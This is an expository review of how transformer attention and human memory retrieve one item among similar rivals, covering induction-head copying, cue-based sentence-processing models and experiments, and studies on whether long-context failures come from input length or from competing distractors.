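A longer cue helps because long sequences recur less often than short ones. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, showed that a two-layer transformer can copy a string by repeatedly looking up its last $n$ tokens, provided that no sequence of $n$ tokens occurs twice. For a random string of length $L$ from an alphabet of $D$ symbols, the probability of such a repeat is less than

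$$\frac{L^2}{D^n}.$$

With 300 random letters, the bound for a five-letter cue is $300^2/26^5$, or about 0.8%. For a three-letter cue it is about 5, which guarantees nothing. Consistent with this, transformers trained on random strings failed to copy strings that contained the same long stretch twice.

An induction head can score short and long cues at the same time. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* describes a circuit in which each matching token multiplies an earlier position's weight. The circuit's first layer adds information about several preceding tokens to each position, so the induction head in the second layer can compare longer stretches. If every matching token counts equally, a position that matches on $m$ tokens has weight $e^{\beta m}$, where $\beta$ sets how selective the head is.

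In the example of the five captains, "Okafor" matches on two tokens and the other four names on one. Leaving aside positions that don't match at all, the head's attention share for "Okafor" is

$$\frac{e^{2\beta}}{e^{2\beta}+4e^{\beta}}=\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+4}.$$

This is 0.40 when $\beta$ is 1 and 0.83 when $\beta$ is 3. With $\beta$ still at 3 but 39 one-token matches instead of four, the head would give "Okafor" only 0.34. A longer cue can therefore pick out the right occurrence, but enough weaker matches can still outweigh it.

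Heads in a model trained on ordinary text favour longer matches. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured attention in Mistral-7B as it processed passages from four novels. On average, a position after a one-token match received 1.7 times the usual attention for its distance. This rose to 3.8 times after a two-token match and 4.6 times after a match of three or more tokens. One head's attention rose from about 21 times the usual level to 176 times when the match grew from one token to two. The second token made much more difference than the third, so the equal weights in the example above are a simplification.

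Matching tokens don't fully explain which earlier occurrence a head copies from. Oskin compared 16 heads that copy from earlier occurrences of the current token with a rule that picks the occurrence with the longest match. The heads and the rule chose the same occurrence only about half the time. In about a tenth of cases, the heads' choice led to the model's prediction and the rule's did not. In around 80% of those cases, the heads' chosen occurrence shared no preceding token with the current text, and in most of them it wasn't the latest occurrence either. It typically came from the same scene or concerned the same person. By construction, these cases have little matching text, so they show that the heads use information other than matching tokens, but not how much the heads rely on it in general.

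### Overlapping episodes

The second experiment in *Beyond Semantics* tested whether models use a two-token cue when a one-token cue is ambiguous. Bajaj and colleagues placed five episodes in a prompt, with 200 random tokens between them. Each episode had a unique first token, then a token that all five shared, then a unique target. The prompt ended with the first two tokens of one episode, which together identified a single target even though the shared token alone matched all five.

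The four transformers and RecurrentGemma gave the correct target the highest probability in most positions. Mamba and Falcon-Mamba did so less reliably, especially for episodes near the end. The probabilities of the other episodes' targets often rose too, so the shared token still caused some interference. The correct target's probability usually remained low. For the last episode, the graphs show it above 10% in Mistral, at roughly 1% in Gemma and at about 0.2% in Llama.

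The abstract of *Beyond Semantics* says that retrieval was weakest for episodes in the middle of the prompt. It links this to "lost in the middle", the finding that models often use information better when it is at either end of a long input. The detailed results only partly support this, and are better evidence that position matters than that the middle is always weakest. In Llama, Mistral, Qwen and RecurrentGemma, retrieval was generally strongest near the end and weaker for earlier episodes. In Mistral and Qwen, the correct target was about twice as likely for the last episode as for the first.

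Removing induction heads made the transformers worse at separating the episodes, and their predictions spread more evenly over the five targets. Removing random heads usually had less effect, though removing 50 or 100 sometimes changed the predictions considerably. In 13 of 16 comparisons in the first experiment, removing induction heads lowered the average probability of the successors more than removing random heads did. The differences were small, with a median of 0.000035 and a maximum of 0.00023, compared with the probability of around 0.001 that an intact model gave each successor.

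State-space models have no attention heads to remove, so the researchers removed channels, the individual numbers in the model's internal vectors. They ranked the channels by how much each appeared to contribute to the correct token. Removing the top 5% reduced the successors' probability by 98% in Mamba and 93% in Falcon-Mamba, compared with 6% and 11% for random channels. In RecurrentGemma, the reduction was 68% for the top channels and 43% for random ones. Removing only 1% gave mixed results, and in Falcon-Mamba removing random channels had the larger effect.

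The researchers chose channels that supported the correct token, so some loss was almost guaranteed. The size of the loss still suggests that a small part of these models does most of the copying. The same copying behaviour and similar position preferences can evidently arise without induction heads.

Saanum and Schulz saw an attention head begin to use a longer cue within a single prompt. They scrambled their phrase in three ways and repeated each version three times in mixed order. Each word was followed by a different word in each version, so one word alone could not identify its successor. The head attended to all versions alike at first, but after the third phrase it attended mainly to earlier copies of the current version. Saanum and Schulz suggest that the head was learning from its errors, but a head that attends more to longer matches might produce much the same pattern.

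### When longer cues also repeat

If a text repeats itself enough, even a long cue matches several places in it. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce strings made of two symbols. They built 1,000-token strings by repeating a block of 4 to 10 tokens and then flipping some tokens at random. All three models copied less accurately when more of the blocks were left intact.

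A model could avoid this problem by tracking position, copying the 400th token after writing 399. Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can do this with rotary position encoding, the method most current models use to represent position. But the small models they trained combined position tracking with matching on nearby text. In one failed copy, the last attention layer attended to the correct position and also to wrong positions nearby, spaced at regular intervals.

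Training data may affect this mixture. *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) reports that small models trained on less repetitive text relied more on matching content and less on calculating position. The model trained on the least repetitive text did well on similarly unrepetitive text but much worse on repetitive text.

The extreme case of a recurring cue is a long run of one letter, where every cue of a given length looks the same and only position can show when to stop. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Copying Under Repetition* that leading models copy random strings almost perfectly but often write too many or too few letters when copying single-letter runs. They also trained small models to copy strings of up to 2,000 letters. Near that limit, a six-layer model with rotary encoding copied 97% of random strings correctly but only 26% of single-letter runs,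 with large differences between training runs. A two-layer model that encoded each token's distance from a start marker copied both kinds perfectly.

### Distance

Copying can also weaken when the cue's only match lies far back. Godey and Artzi (2026) tested 1.7-billion-parameter models on repeated random sequences, as in the test for induction heads, in *Copy-Paste Language Models*. Ordinary models' loss on the repeat rose as the sequence grew. With 1,024 random tokens and their repeat, the ordinary model with full attention had a loss of 13.8. Guessing uniformly over the vocabulary would have given 10.8, so the model was confidently wrong, even though the whole sequence fitted within its training context.

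Recurring cues can't explain much of this. A loss of 10.8 corresponds to about 49,000 equally likely tokens, so only about 2% of 1,024 random tokens would have a duplicate in the sequence. But distance and the total number of stored tokens grew together, and the test does not separate their effects.

Godey and Artzi's alternative adds a component that copies directly from the context. It gives each earlier position a share, as an attention head does, but then adds up the shares of positions that hold the same token and uses the totals as probabilities. The model's final probability for a token $v$ is

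$$p(v) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}(v),$$

where $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary prediction, $p_{\text{copy}}$ is the copying component's prediction, and $\lambda$ is how strongly the model relies on copying at that point. If "Stone" appears at two positions with shares of 0.5 and 0.2, then $p_{\text{copy}}$ for "Stone" is 0.7.

With this component, the models with full attention predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length tested, but they had far fewer induction heads than ordinary models. At a total length of 128 tokens, four heads scored above 0.3 for induction, compared with 13 to 15. The number of induction heads is therefore a poor guide to how well a model copies.

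Godey and Artzi attribute much of the improvement to the copying component's effect on training. An ordinary model converts a relatively short vector into scores for the whole vocabulary, and most of the training signal disappears as it passes back through that step. The copying component gives the signal another route, and most of the improvement went away when the researchers blocked that route. Some of the weakness of ordinary models over distance may therefore come from how they learn to copy rather than from a limit on how far attention can reach. The largest model tested had 1.7 billion parameters, and leading models copy random strings almost perfectly, which suggests that larger models may partly overcome the problem.

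Distance also affects some cues more than others. Oskin placed an item among three similar ones in a long document and asked about it by name or by a description that shared no content word with the passage. When the item was about 1,000 tokens back, descriptions worked at least nine times in ten. At 32,000 tokens they almost never worked in any model tested, but Mistral-7B still answered about nine in ten questions that used the exact name.

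## What does human sentence processing show about interference?

Readers also have to find one earlier item among several similar ones. Someone who reads "The resident who was living near the dangerous neighbour was complaining" has to work out who was complaining. Several words separate "was complaining" from its subject, and many psychologists think people can keep only one to three items in the focus of attention, so the reader has to retrieve "the resident" from memory on reaching the verb.

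In cue-based retrieval theory, this search starts with cues from the verb, such as "grammatical subject" and "animate". Memory compares them with all the stored items at once instead of scanning back word by word. The cues work much like an attention head's query. The item the reader needs, called the target, usually matches best. Similarity-based interference occurs when a distractor that also matches some of the cues, such as the animate "neighbour", slows the search or is retrieved instead of the target.

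In "The key to the cabinets are", the verb calls for a plural subject. "Key" matches only the subject cue and "cabinets" only the plural cue, and a reader who retrieves "cabinets" may not notice the error. Speakers often make the same mistake, which linguists call agreement attraction. "The drawer with the knife cut the bread" is an example of semantic attraction. The sentence is grammatical, but drawers don't cut bread. A reader who retrieves "knife" as the subject may find nothing odd.

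### The Lewis and Vasishth model

*An Activation-Based Model of Sentence Processing as Skilled Memory Retrieval* (Lewis and Vasishth, 2005) turned the theory into equations using ACT-R, a general computer model of human memory and thought. The resulting model keeps no explicit record of word order, so it relies entirely on the cues to tell items apart.

Each item $i$ in memory has a base activation, which rises whenever the reader retrieves the item and decays in between:

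$$B_i = \ln\left(\sum_{j=1}^{n} t_j^{-d}\right)$$

Here $t_j$ is the time since the $j$th of $n$ retrievals, and the decay rate $d$ is 0.5. If a reader has retrieved an item only once, its base activation is 0 one second after that retrieval and about −0.69 four seconds after it.

The cues then add to the activation of every item they match:

$$A_i = B_i + \sum_j W_j S_{ji}, \qquad S_{ji} = S - \ln(\text{fan}_j)$$

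$W_j$ is the weight of cue $j$, and the weights add up to 1. $S_{ji}$ is the strength of the link between cue $j$ and item $i$. It starts from a maximum $S$, which Lewis and Vasishth set to 1.5, and shrinks as the number of items that match the cue, $\text{fan}_j$, grows. A cue that matches many items therefore helps each of them less.

Activation determines how long retrieval takes:

$$T_i = F e^{-A_i}$$

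The constant $F$ is 0.14 seconds. Suppose that a verb supplies two cues of equal weight, that only the target matches them, and that its base activation is 0. Its total activation is 1.5, and retrieval takes about 31 milliseconds (ms). If a distractor now matches one of the cues, that cue's strength falls by $\ln 2$. Because the cue has a weight of ½, the target's activation falls by half that amount, and retrieval takes about 44 ms:

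$$\frac{T_{\text{after}}}{T_{\text{before}}} = e^{\frac{1}{2}\ln 2} = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$$

Each further doubling of the number of matching items multiplies the time by 1.41, so the time is twice as long with four matching items as with one. If the verb supplied only this one cue, doubling the number of items would double the time. The equation stops making sense when many items match. With $S$ at 1.5, the strength turns negative at five items, so matching a cue would lower an item's activation.

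The model can also retrieve the wrong item. Engelmann, Jäger and Vasishth (2019), in *The Effect of Prominence and Cue Association on Retrieval Processes*, describe retrieval as a race. Each item's activation fluctuates randomly, and the item that is most active at that moment wins, provided it exceeds a minimum. Leaving that minimum aside, the probability of retrieving item $i$ is

$$P(i) = \Pr(A_i + \varepsilon_i > A_k + \varepsilon_k \ \text{for every other item } k),$$

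where each $\varepsilon$ is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. For a target and one distractor, this becomes

$$P(\text{target}) = \Phi\left(\frac{A_{\text{target}} - A_{\text{distractor}}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the worked case, if the distractor also has a base activation of 0, the target leads by 0.75. With $\sigma$ at 0.3, it wins about 96% of the time. If each noun matches one cue, as in "The key to the cabinets are", and their base activations are equal, the wrong noun wins half the time.

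### Why a distractor can speed up reading

Both nouns in "The key to the cabinet is" match the singular cue, so the theory predicts that people will read "is" more slowly than in "The key to the cabinets is", where only "key" matches.

Cue-based retrieval makes the opposite prediction for ungrammatical sentences. People should read "are" faster in "The key to the cabinets are" than in "The key to the cabinet are". "Cabinets" matches the plural cue and "key" does not, so the two nouns don't weaken each other's cues. Reading time then depends on whichever noun is retrieved first. When the two nouns have similar retrieval times, the first retrieval takes less time on average than retrieving either noun would alone.

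*Interference patterns in subject-verb agreement and reflexives revisited* (Jäger, Mertzen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two processes that take 500 and 520 ms on average, each with a standard deviation of 50 ms. If the first to finish determines the reading time, the average reading time is about 481 ms. If the second process instead takes 620 ms on average, it rarely finishes first, and the average reading time is about 499 ms.

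Researchers call the slowdown inhibitory interference and the speed-up facilitatory interference. The second term can be misleading, because readers speed up partly by accepting the wrong noun. Reading times alone therefore don't show how well someone understood a sentence.

### Experiments on slower reading

Van Dyke and Lewis (2003) tried to separate interference from the decay that comes with distance in *Distinguishing effects of structure and decay on attachment and repair*. In three experiments they tested people's judgements or comprehension after reading, and in another they measured reading as it happened. People read more slowly and understood less when a noun between the subject and its verb was itself the subject of a clause. Lewis and Vasishth's model later accounted for 77% of the variation in the reading times.

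In that design, making the distractor a subject also added a clause boundary just before the verb, which could slow reading by itself. *Syntactic and semantic interference in sentence comprehension* tested a similar contrast but put an adverb before the verb, so that any slowdown from the boundary would occur on the adverb instead. Its English sentences were about an attorney "whose secretary had forgotten that the visitor was important" and who "frequently complained". In other versions, the visitor was not a subject ("forgotten about the important visitor") or a meeting replaced the visitor. The study tracked the eye movements of 61 English and 121 German readers.

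One measure was the time from first reaching the verb to moving past it, including any return to earlier words. In English, a subject distractor added 3 to 51 ms to this time, and an animate distractor added 0 to 38 ms. These ranges are 95% credible intervals, which contain the true effect with 95% probability given the data and the statistical model. In German, the interval for a subject distractor was −2 to 35 ms. An animate distractor had no clear effect at the verb, but it slowed the first reading of the next words by 2 to 22 ms.

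The effect was easier to see in comprehension. An animate distractor lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points in English and 11 in German. Mertzen (2021), in *A cross-linguistic investigation of similarity-based interference in sentence comprehension*, reports that when the correct answer was the attorney, English readers wrongly chose the secretary 35% to 39% of the time, even when the third noun was a meeting.

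Van Dyke and McElree (2006) put the distractors outside the sentence. Fifty-six people read sentences such as "It was the boat that the guy who lived by the sea sailed". In another version, "fixed" replaced "sailed". Before some sentences, the participants memorised the words "table", "sink" and "truck". People can fix all three objects but can't sail them, so the list should slow reading at "fixed" more than at "sailed". Sentences without a list controlled for any difference between the verbs.

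The list's extra effect at "fixed" was 41 ms, with a standard error of 20 ms. Van Dyke and McElree found that the effect was statistically significant when they averaged over participants and when they averaged over sentences, but not in a test that combined the two ($p$ = 0.13). This is weaker evidence than the clear support they claimed for the idea that cues become overloaded when they match several items. In 2014, Van Dyke and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same sentences and found an effect only on later comprehension, not on reading times.

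Mertzen, Laurinavichyute and colleagues (2020), in *A pre-registered large-sample investigation of similarity-based interference in English, German and Russian*, tested for interference again with 75 English, 122 German and 120 Russian readers. Each person read one set of sentences followed by hard questions and another followed by easy ones. The researchers had decided in advance to treat anything within 20 ms of zero as no effect, and all six estimates fell in that range. This is a weak test, because a real effect of 10 or 15 ms would also have counted as none.

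Mertzen's fuller analysis compared how well models with and without the effect fitted the data. The only sign of the predicted effect was in English with easy questions, where the interval for the first reading of the verb was 0 to 18 ms. Mertzen had expected interference to be stronger with hard questions. In Russian with hard questions, the effect was in the opposite direction, with an interval of −17 to −1 ms. Most of the other comparisons gave moderate evidence against any effect.

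The participants remembered fewer of the listed words than those in the 2006 study, perhaps because they memorised them silently instead of reading them aloud. But the results were similar when Mertzen used only the trials with perfect recall. The sentences also differed from the originals. Case endings in German and Russian may have made the target easier to pick out, but the study did not vary case, so it did not test this.

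The list also came before the sentence, so this tested proactive interference, in which older information disrupts newer information. Distractors between the subject and its verb usually have a larger effect. The failed replications are therefore evidence against strong interference from an unrelated word list, but weaker evidence about interference from nouns within a sentence.

### The 2017 meta-analysis

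In 2017, Jäger, Engelmann and Vasishth combined 77 comparisons from published reading studies. Engelmann and colleagues then checked the results against the 2005 model. This table separates sentences by whether the target matches all the cues, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| | Target matches all cues | Target matches some cues |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | Slower | Faster |
| Subject and verb, agreement in number | No clear effect | 22 ms faster (9 to 36) |
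| Subject and verb, other cues | 13 ms slower (2 to 28) | No data |
| Reflexives and reciprocals ("themselves", "each other") | No clear effect | Slower |

Two of the five results fit the model. Two others showed no clear effect, which may not count against it, because most of the studies were too small to detect effects of this size. The slowdown for reflexives and reciprocals contradicts the model. Engelmann and colleagues ran the model with 10,980 combinations of settings, and it never predicted a speed-up for full matches or a slowdown for partial ones.

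Wagers, Lau and Phillips offer one explanation for the missing slowdown in number agreement. A singular subject leads the reader to expect a singular verb, so the reader may not need to search memory on reaching "is". The reader searches only when the verb clashes with that expectation, as "are" does after "the key".

Engelmann and colleagues instead revised the model. In the original, a distractor weakens a shared cue by the same amount no matter how active the distractor is. In the revised version, its effect depends on its prominence, for example whether it is a subject or the topic of the passage. When the target matches all the cues, a moderately prominent distractor slows retrieval, while a very prominent one is often retrieved instead of the target, which makes retrieval faster. They also let one cue match several features to varying degrees, so a cue for one feature can partly activate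 items that have another. This helps the model produce the slowdown for reflexives and reciprocals.

The revised model fits the published results better, but it also has more flexibility to fit them. Engelmann and colleagues concluded that the studies were too weak to distinguish between the two versions.

### A larger test of reflexives

In 2013, Dillon and colleagues had 40 people read ungrammatical sentences such as "The amateur bodybuilder who worked with the personal trainers amazingly injured themselves". The plural "trainers" had no clear effect on reading speed with "themselves", but it sped up reading in similar sentences with a wrong plural verb. They concluded that readers find the noun a reflexive refers to by sentence structure alone and ignore whether that noun is singular or plural. The result mattered because it suggested that readers might search for a reflexive's noun and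 a verb's subject in different ways.

Jäger and colleagues reanalysed these data and found that they did not establish a difference between the two types of sentence. They estimated that a study with 40 readers would have only about a 13% chance of detecting the effect that the model predicted for reflexives. They then repeated the experiment with the same sentences and 181 readers, and measured the total time each reader's eyes spent on the critical words:

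| Effect of a plural distractor in ungrammatical sentences | 40 readers | 181 readers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plural verb | 60 ms faster (5 to 112 faster) | 22 ms faster (46 faster to 3 slower) |
| "Themselves" | 18 ms faster (72 faster to 36 slower) | 23 ms faster (48 faster to 2 slower) |

In the larger study, the two effects were almost identical. The combined estimate was a speed-up of 23 ms (interval 5 to 41 ms), close to the model's prediction. This contradicts the slowdown for reflexives in the meta-analysis, but Jäger and colleagues give the meta-analysis less weight because it is affected by the flaws of the small studies it combines.

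The estimated slowdown in grammatical sentences was 9 ms, but this was uncertain, with an interval from 9 ms faster to 28 ms slower. The model had predicted a slowdown of 3 to 56 ms, so the result neither confirms nor rules out its prediction.

One exploratory result still partly supports the earlier claim. Jäger and colleagues also counted how often readers looked back from the critical words when they first reached them. In ungrammatical sentences, a plural distractor reduced these looks back for verbs but not for reflexives. Readers may rely on sentence structure at first and consider number later. The statistical evidence for the difference between verbs and reflexives was weak, and the original data had not shown it.

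### Storage or retrieval?

Similar items could also interfere with each other before any search begins, which psychologists call encoding interference. In Oberauer and Kliegl's 2006 model of memory, each item is a bundle of features, and items that share features compete for them. An item that loses some of its features becomes harder to retrieve, whatever cues the reader uses.

*Teasing apart retrieval and encoding interference in the processing of anaphors* distinguishes two accounts of interference. If interference arises in storage, any shared feature can cause it, but if it arises in retrieval, only features that the reader uses as cues matter. Both accounts could be true.

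Some findings are hard to explain by retrieval alone. *Retrieval and Encoding Interference* describes experiments by Gordon and colleagues with sentences such as "It was the barber that the lawyer saw in the parking lot". People read such sentences faster and understood them better when one noun was a name and the other a description, as in "It was John that the lawyer saw". The verb "saw" doesn't indicate whether its object is a name or a description, so replacing a description with a name should not affect a search based on the verb's cues. It could affect storage, because two descriptions are more alike than a description and a name.

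The sentences about the attorney raise a similar problem. Both English and German readers slowed down at the adverb, before they reached the verb that should have started the search. In English, a subject distractor added 15 to 64 ms at the adverb, and an animate distractor added 7 to 57 ms. Damage to the stored nouns could explain this, but readers could also have anticipated the verb and started looking for its subject early. Some of the delay may also have carried over from the previous clause.

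Agreement attraction is better evidence for retrieval. If the plural of "cabinets" had spread to "key" in memory, readers should sometimes find the correct wording "The key to the cabinets is" ungrammatical. From seven experiments, Wagers and colleagues concluded that attraction in reading arises when the verb prompts readers to return to the subject, not because they have stored the wrong number for it.

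The word-list experiment has the cleanest design for separating the two accounts. Its participants stored the same words and the same boat whether the verb was "sailed" or "fixed", so damage in storage should have affected both versions equally. Any extra delay at "fixed" would have to come from the search. But the original effect was uncertain and replications mostly failed to find it, so the experiment has not settled the dispute.

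In 2023, Yadav and colleagues reported that a model combining the two explanations, with interference in both storage and retrieval, fit the data on number agreement better than Lewis and Vasishth's model did.

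## Does retrieval fail because of length or because of rivals?

When a language model misses a fact in a long document, the cause could be the document's length or its content. Length and content usually change together, because a longer document tends to contain more passages that resemble the one the question is about. In 2025, Chroma's *Context Rot* reported that 18 models became less reliable as their inputs grew, even on simple tasks, and researchers now call this problem "context rot". To find its cause, they have to vary length or content while holding the other fixed.

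In these experiments, the evidence is the passage that contains the correct answer. A rival is a distractor that gives a different answer to the same question, such as a second code for the same safe. Neutral filler neither resembles nor contradicts the evidence.

### The evidence's share of attention

For a single evidence token with score $s_*$, the softmax formula for attention shares becomes

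$$a_* = \frac{e^{s_*}}{e^{s_*} + \sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

where the sum covers all the other tokens. Suppose that the evidence scores 12 and each of 32,000 filler tokens scores 0. The evidence contributes $e^{12}$, or about 162,755, and each filler token contributes 1. The evidence's share is therefore 162,755/194,755, or about 0.84.

If we add three rivals that score 11.5, each contributes about 98,716 and the evidence's share drops to about 0.33. One rival takes as much attention as nearly 99,000 filler tokens. Deleting all the filler would then raise the share only to 0.35.

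Filler still has a cost if there is enough of it. With $n$ filler tokens that all score $g$ below the evidence, the share is

$$a_* = \frac{1}{1 + n e^{-g}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g = \ln n + \ln\frac{a_*}{1-a_*}.$$

To keep half of the attention, the evidence must score $\ln n$ higher than each of the $n$ filler tokens. That lead is 10.4 for 32,000 filler tokens and 13.8 for a million, and each doubling of the filler adds 0.69.

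### Why attention spreads out

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that attention must eventually spread out in any transformer of the usual kind. If the highest and lowest of $n$ scores differ by $\delta$, every token's share lies between

$$\frac{1}{n}e^{-\delta} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{n}e^{\delta}.$$

The second step of the proof shows that $\delta$ has an upper bound. A model's vocabulary is finite, so its token vectors start within a limited region. Each layer is a continuous function, and attention only averages vectors, so the vectors and the scores computed from them stay bounded however long the input is. As $n$ grows, every token's share of attention must therefore fall towards zero.

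The theorem doesn't establish how soon this happens. Veličković and colleagues gave two Gemma models a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured the spread of scores in each head. In the two-billion-parameter model, the average spread was 5.69, which limits any one token to about 7% of the attention at that length. But the widest spread was 14.78, and a head with that spread could give one token about 72% of its attention even with a million others in the input, if all the others had the lowest score. So the limit allows accurate retrieval over very long inputs if a few heads are selective enough.

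Other forms of attention avoid the limit. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) describes a replacement for softmax that can give low-scoring tokens a share of exactly zero, so the lead the evidence needs no longer depends on length. *DashAttention* (2026) proves that attention also stays concentrated if a model applies softmax only to the $k$ highest scores. These methods keep filler from taking attention away from the evidence, but rivals are among the tokens most likely to be kept. In the worked example, keeping only the four highest scores would leave the evidence with a share of 0.35.

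Real distractors don't all have the same score. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, treated their scores as independent random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The more draws there are, the higher the highest one is likely to be. If a single distractor scores above some level $b$, the evidence no longer gets enough attention and the model falls back on its accuracy without the evidence, $a_0$. Accuracy with $N$ distractors then satisfies

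$$A_N \le a_0 + (1-a_0)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{\sigma}\right)^{N},$$

with $\Phi$ as in the retrieval race between two nouns. If $b$ is four standard deviations above the distractors' average, the chance that none of them exceeds it is 97% with 1,000 distractors but only 36% with 32,000. To hold accuracy steady, the evidence's lead has to grow roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. This is slower than the logarithmic growth in the filler calculation because the bound considers only the strongest distractor and ignores the combined weight of the rest. It's a minimum requirement, and meeting it doesn't guarantee success.

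Ghaffari and colleagues checked these assumptions in two small models and found that the attention given to distractor sentences did not follow a normal distribution. With 100 sentences, it wasn't independent either. The predicted maximum was still roughly right in Llama 3 8B, where the observed maximum was 93% to 97% of the prediction. In Gemma 3 4B, the prediction was close with 20 and 100 distractors but far too low with 50.

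A bigger difficulty is deciding what $N$ should count. Gemma retrieved a code perfectly from 400 generic sentences, so most of those sentences evidently didn't compete with it. Ghaffari and colleagues therefore define $N$ as the number of distractors whose scores are close to the evidence's score. They did not measure $N$ directly, which makes the bound hard to test.

### Same length, different text

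Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested length and content separately in five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each context contained one statement of the form "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for that code. Liu kept the total length and the position of that statement the same and changed only the surrounding text, which was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence in the neutral condition and more statements about secret codes in the competing condition.

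From 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B had an accuracy of 0.96 to 1.00 with neutral text and 0.11 to 0.21 with competing text. At 32,000 tokens, the neutral numbers raised the loss on the correct code by a median of 0.004 nats, compared with 4.76 nats for the competing statements. Three of the other four models were also almost perfectly accurate with neutral text up to 4,000 tokens. The fourth, OLMo-2-1B, had an accuracy of 0.91 at 2,048 tokens.

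Liu also measured the share of attention that the evidence received, averaged over the eight heads in each model that attended to it most when there was no surrounding text. Competing text lowered the average share from 0.51–0.77, depending on the model, to 0.17–0.31. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of the share explained 35% to 58% of the variance in loss, while the logarithm of the length explained 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the share fell to about 0.35 and then rose steeply.

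That comparison was a weak test of length, because all those trials used contexts of 512 to 2,048 tokens. Liu found a similar gap between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens in two models, but that is also only a fourfold range. When the context contained no rivals, attention share explained just 2% to 10% of the variance. Liu did not change the attention to see whether the answers changed, so the results don't show that a low share causes the errors. They also come from one synthetic task in which the model copies a value from its context. Recall from training may be more fragile, since irrelevant prefixes usually weakened the correct answer in tests by Kukreja and colleagues.

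The drop in accuracy also has a simpler explanation, which is that the competing statements made the question ambiguous. They used 51 nouns, so some of them gave another code for the river, and nothing in the context indicated which code was right. No method of retrieval could have answered reliably. At 32,768 tokens, about 50 statements on average gave a rival code. A model that divided its probability evenly among all the river's codes would lose about 3.9 nats, most of the 4.76 that Liu observed.

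The same problem affects an experiment by Ghaffari and colleagues, who placed exact rivals among 50 distractors and asked Gemma 3 4B for a code. Accuracy fell from 100% to 67% with one rival, 33% with two and 7% with five, with 15 trials per condition. Picking at random among the matching sentences would have given 50%, 33% and 17%.

Liu's contexts without rivals are therefore more informative about retrieval errors. They still contained many statements in the same format about other nouns, and accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00. So at up to 2,048 tokens, neither length nor a shared format lowered accuracy much in most of these models. Liu couldn't test the effect of a shared format alone at 4,096 tokens or more, because every competing context of that length contained at least one rival.

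### Losses when the filler is hidden

The strongest case for length as the cause comes from Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put the evidence at the start of the input, then filler, then the question, and separately tested whether models could recite the evidence and the question. When essays extended the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited both exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, yet its accuracy on those questions fell by 24.2%.

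Essays can still distract a model, so Du and colleagues next hid the filler. They blocked all attention to it but left the evidence and the question as far apart as before. Filler that receives no attention can't dilute the evidence's share. Accuracy fell anyway, by this many percentage points with 30,000 hidden tokens:

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy without filler | Loss | Mistral-7B: accuracy without filler | Loss |
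|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0% | 50.0 | 66.0% | 34.0 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 86.1% | 19.6 | 64.5% | 15.1 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 62.8% | 21.1 | 53.8% | 11.8 |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 57.3% | 50.0 | 34.8% | 7.9 |

Liu objects that hiding filler creates an input unlike anything in training. The model's position numbers jump by thousands between one visible token and the next, whereas ordinary text has a token at every position. To test this, Liu ran the code-retrieval task with the same filler either hidden or visible. With 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy was 0.96 to 0.99 when the filler was visible and 0.48 to 0.54 when it was hidden. Here the loss came from hiding the text, since the visible text was just as long. The smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B was much less affected.

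This weakens the hidden-filler result as evidence about length, but it doesn't settle whether length hurts reasoning. Liu repeated the experiment on MMLU with two other models, which lost 11 to 18 points with 30,000 hidden filler tokens. There was no matching test with visible filler at that length. The only direct comparison of hidden and visible filler used Qwen2.5-1.5B at 4,096 tokens, where accuracy was 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with visible neutral text, 53.9% with hidden filler and 36.0% with visible whitespace.

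Whitespace contains no rivals and almost no content, so its effect is hard to explain as competition. Liu saw no such loss at 2,048 tokens, which suggests that the amount of whitespace matters. Du and colleagues also found losses when they placed the whitespace before the evidence, so that the evidence came right before the question. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, Llama lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17. Distance between the evidence and the question can't explain those losses. But thousands of consecutive spaces are rare in training, so unfamiliar input may account for part of the effect.

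The larger commercial models in the study mostly coped better with whitespace. GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points, and Gemini 2.0 improved on the maths problems. Claude lost 67.6 points on MMLU, but its published figures on two other tasks are identical, so its results may contain an error.

### Harder distractors at a fixed length

Other studies avoid the ambiguity in Liu's competing condition by using distractors that are relevant to the question but don't answer it. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) built contexts of up to 128,000 tokens around one passage that answered a question. For hard distractors, they took Wikipedia passages that a keyword search ranked as relevant and used a language model to remove any that contained the answer. They filled the remaining space with random Wikipedia passages or a few sentences repeated over and over.

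In one test at 128,000 tokens, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total loss in accuracy came as hard distractors rose from none to 10% of the distracting text. If each hard distractor did equal harm, the first 10% would have caused 10% of the loss.

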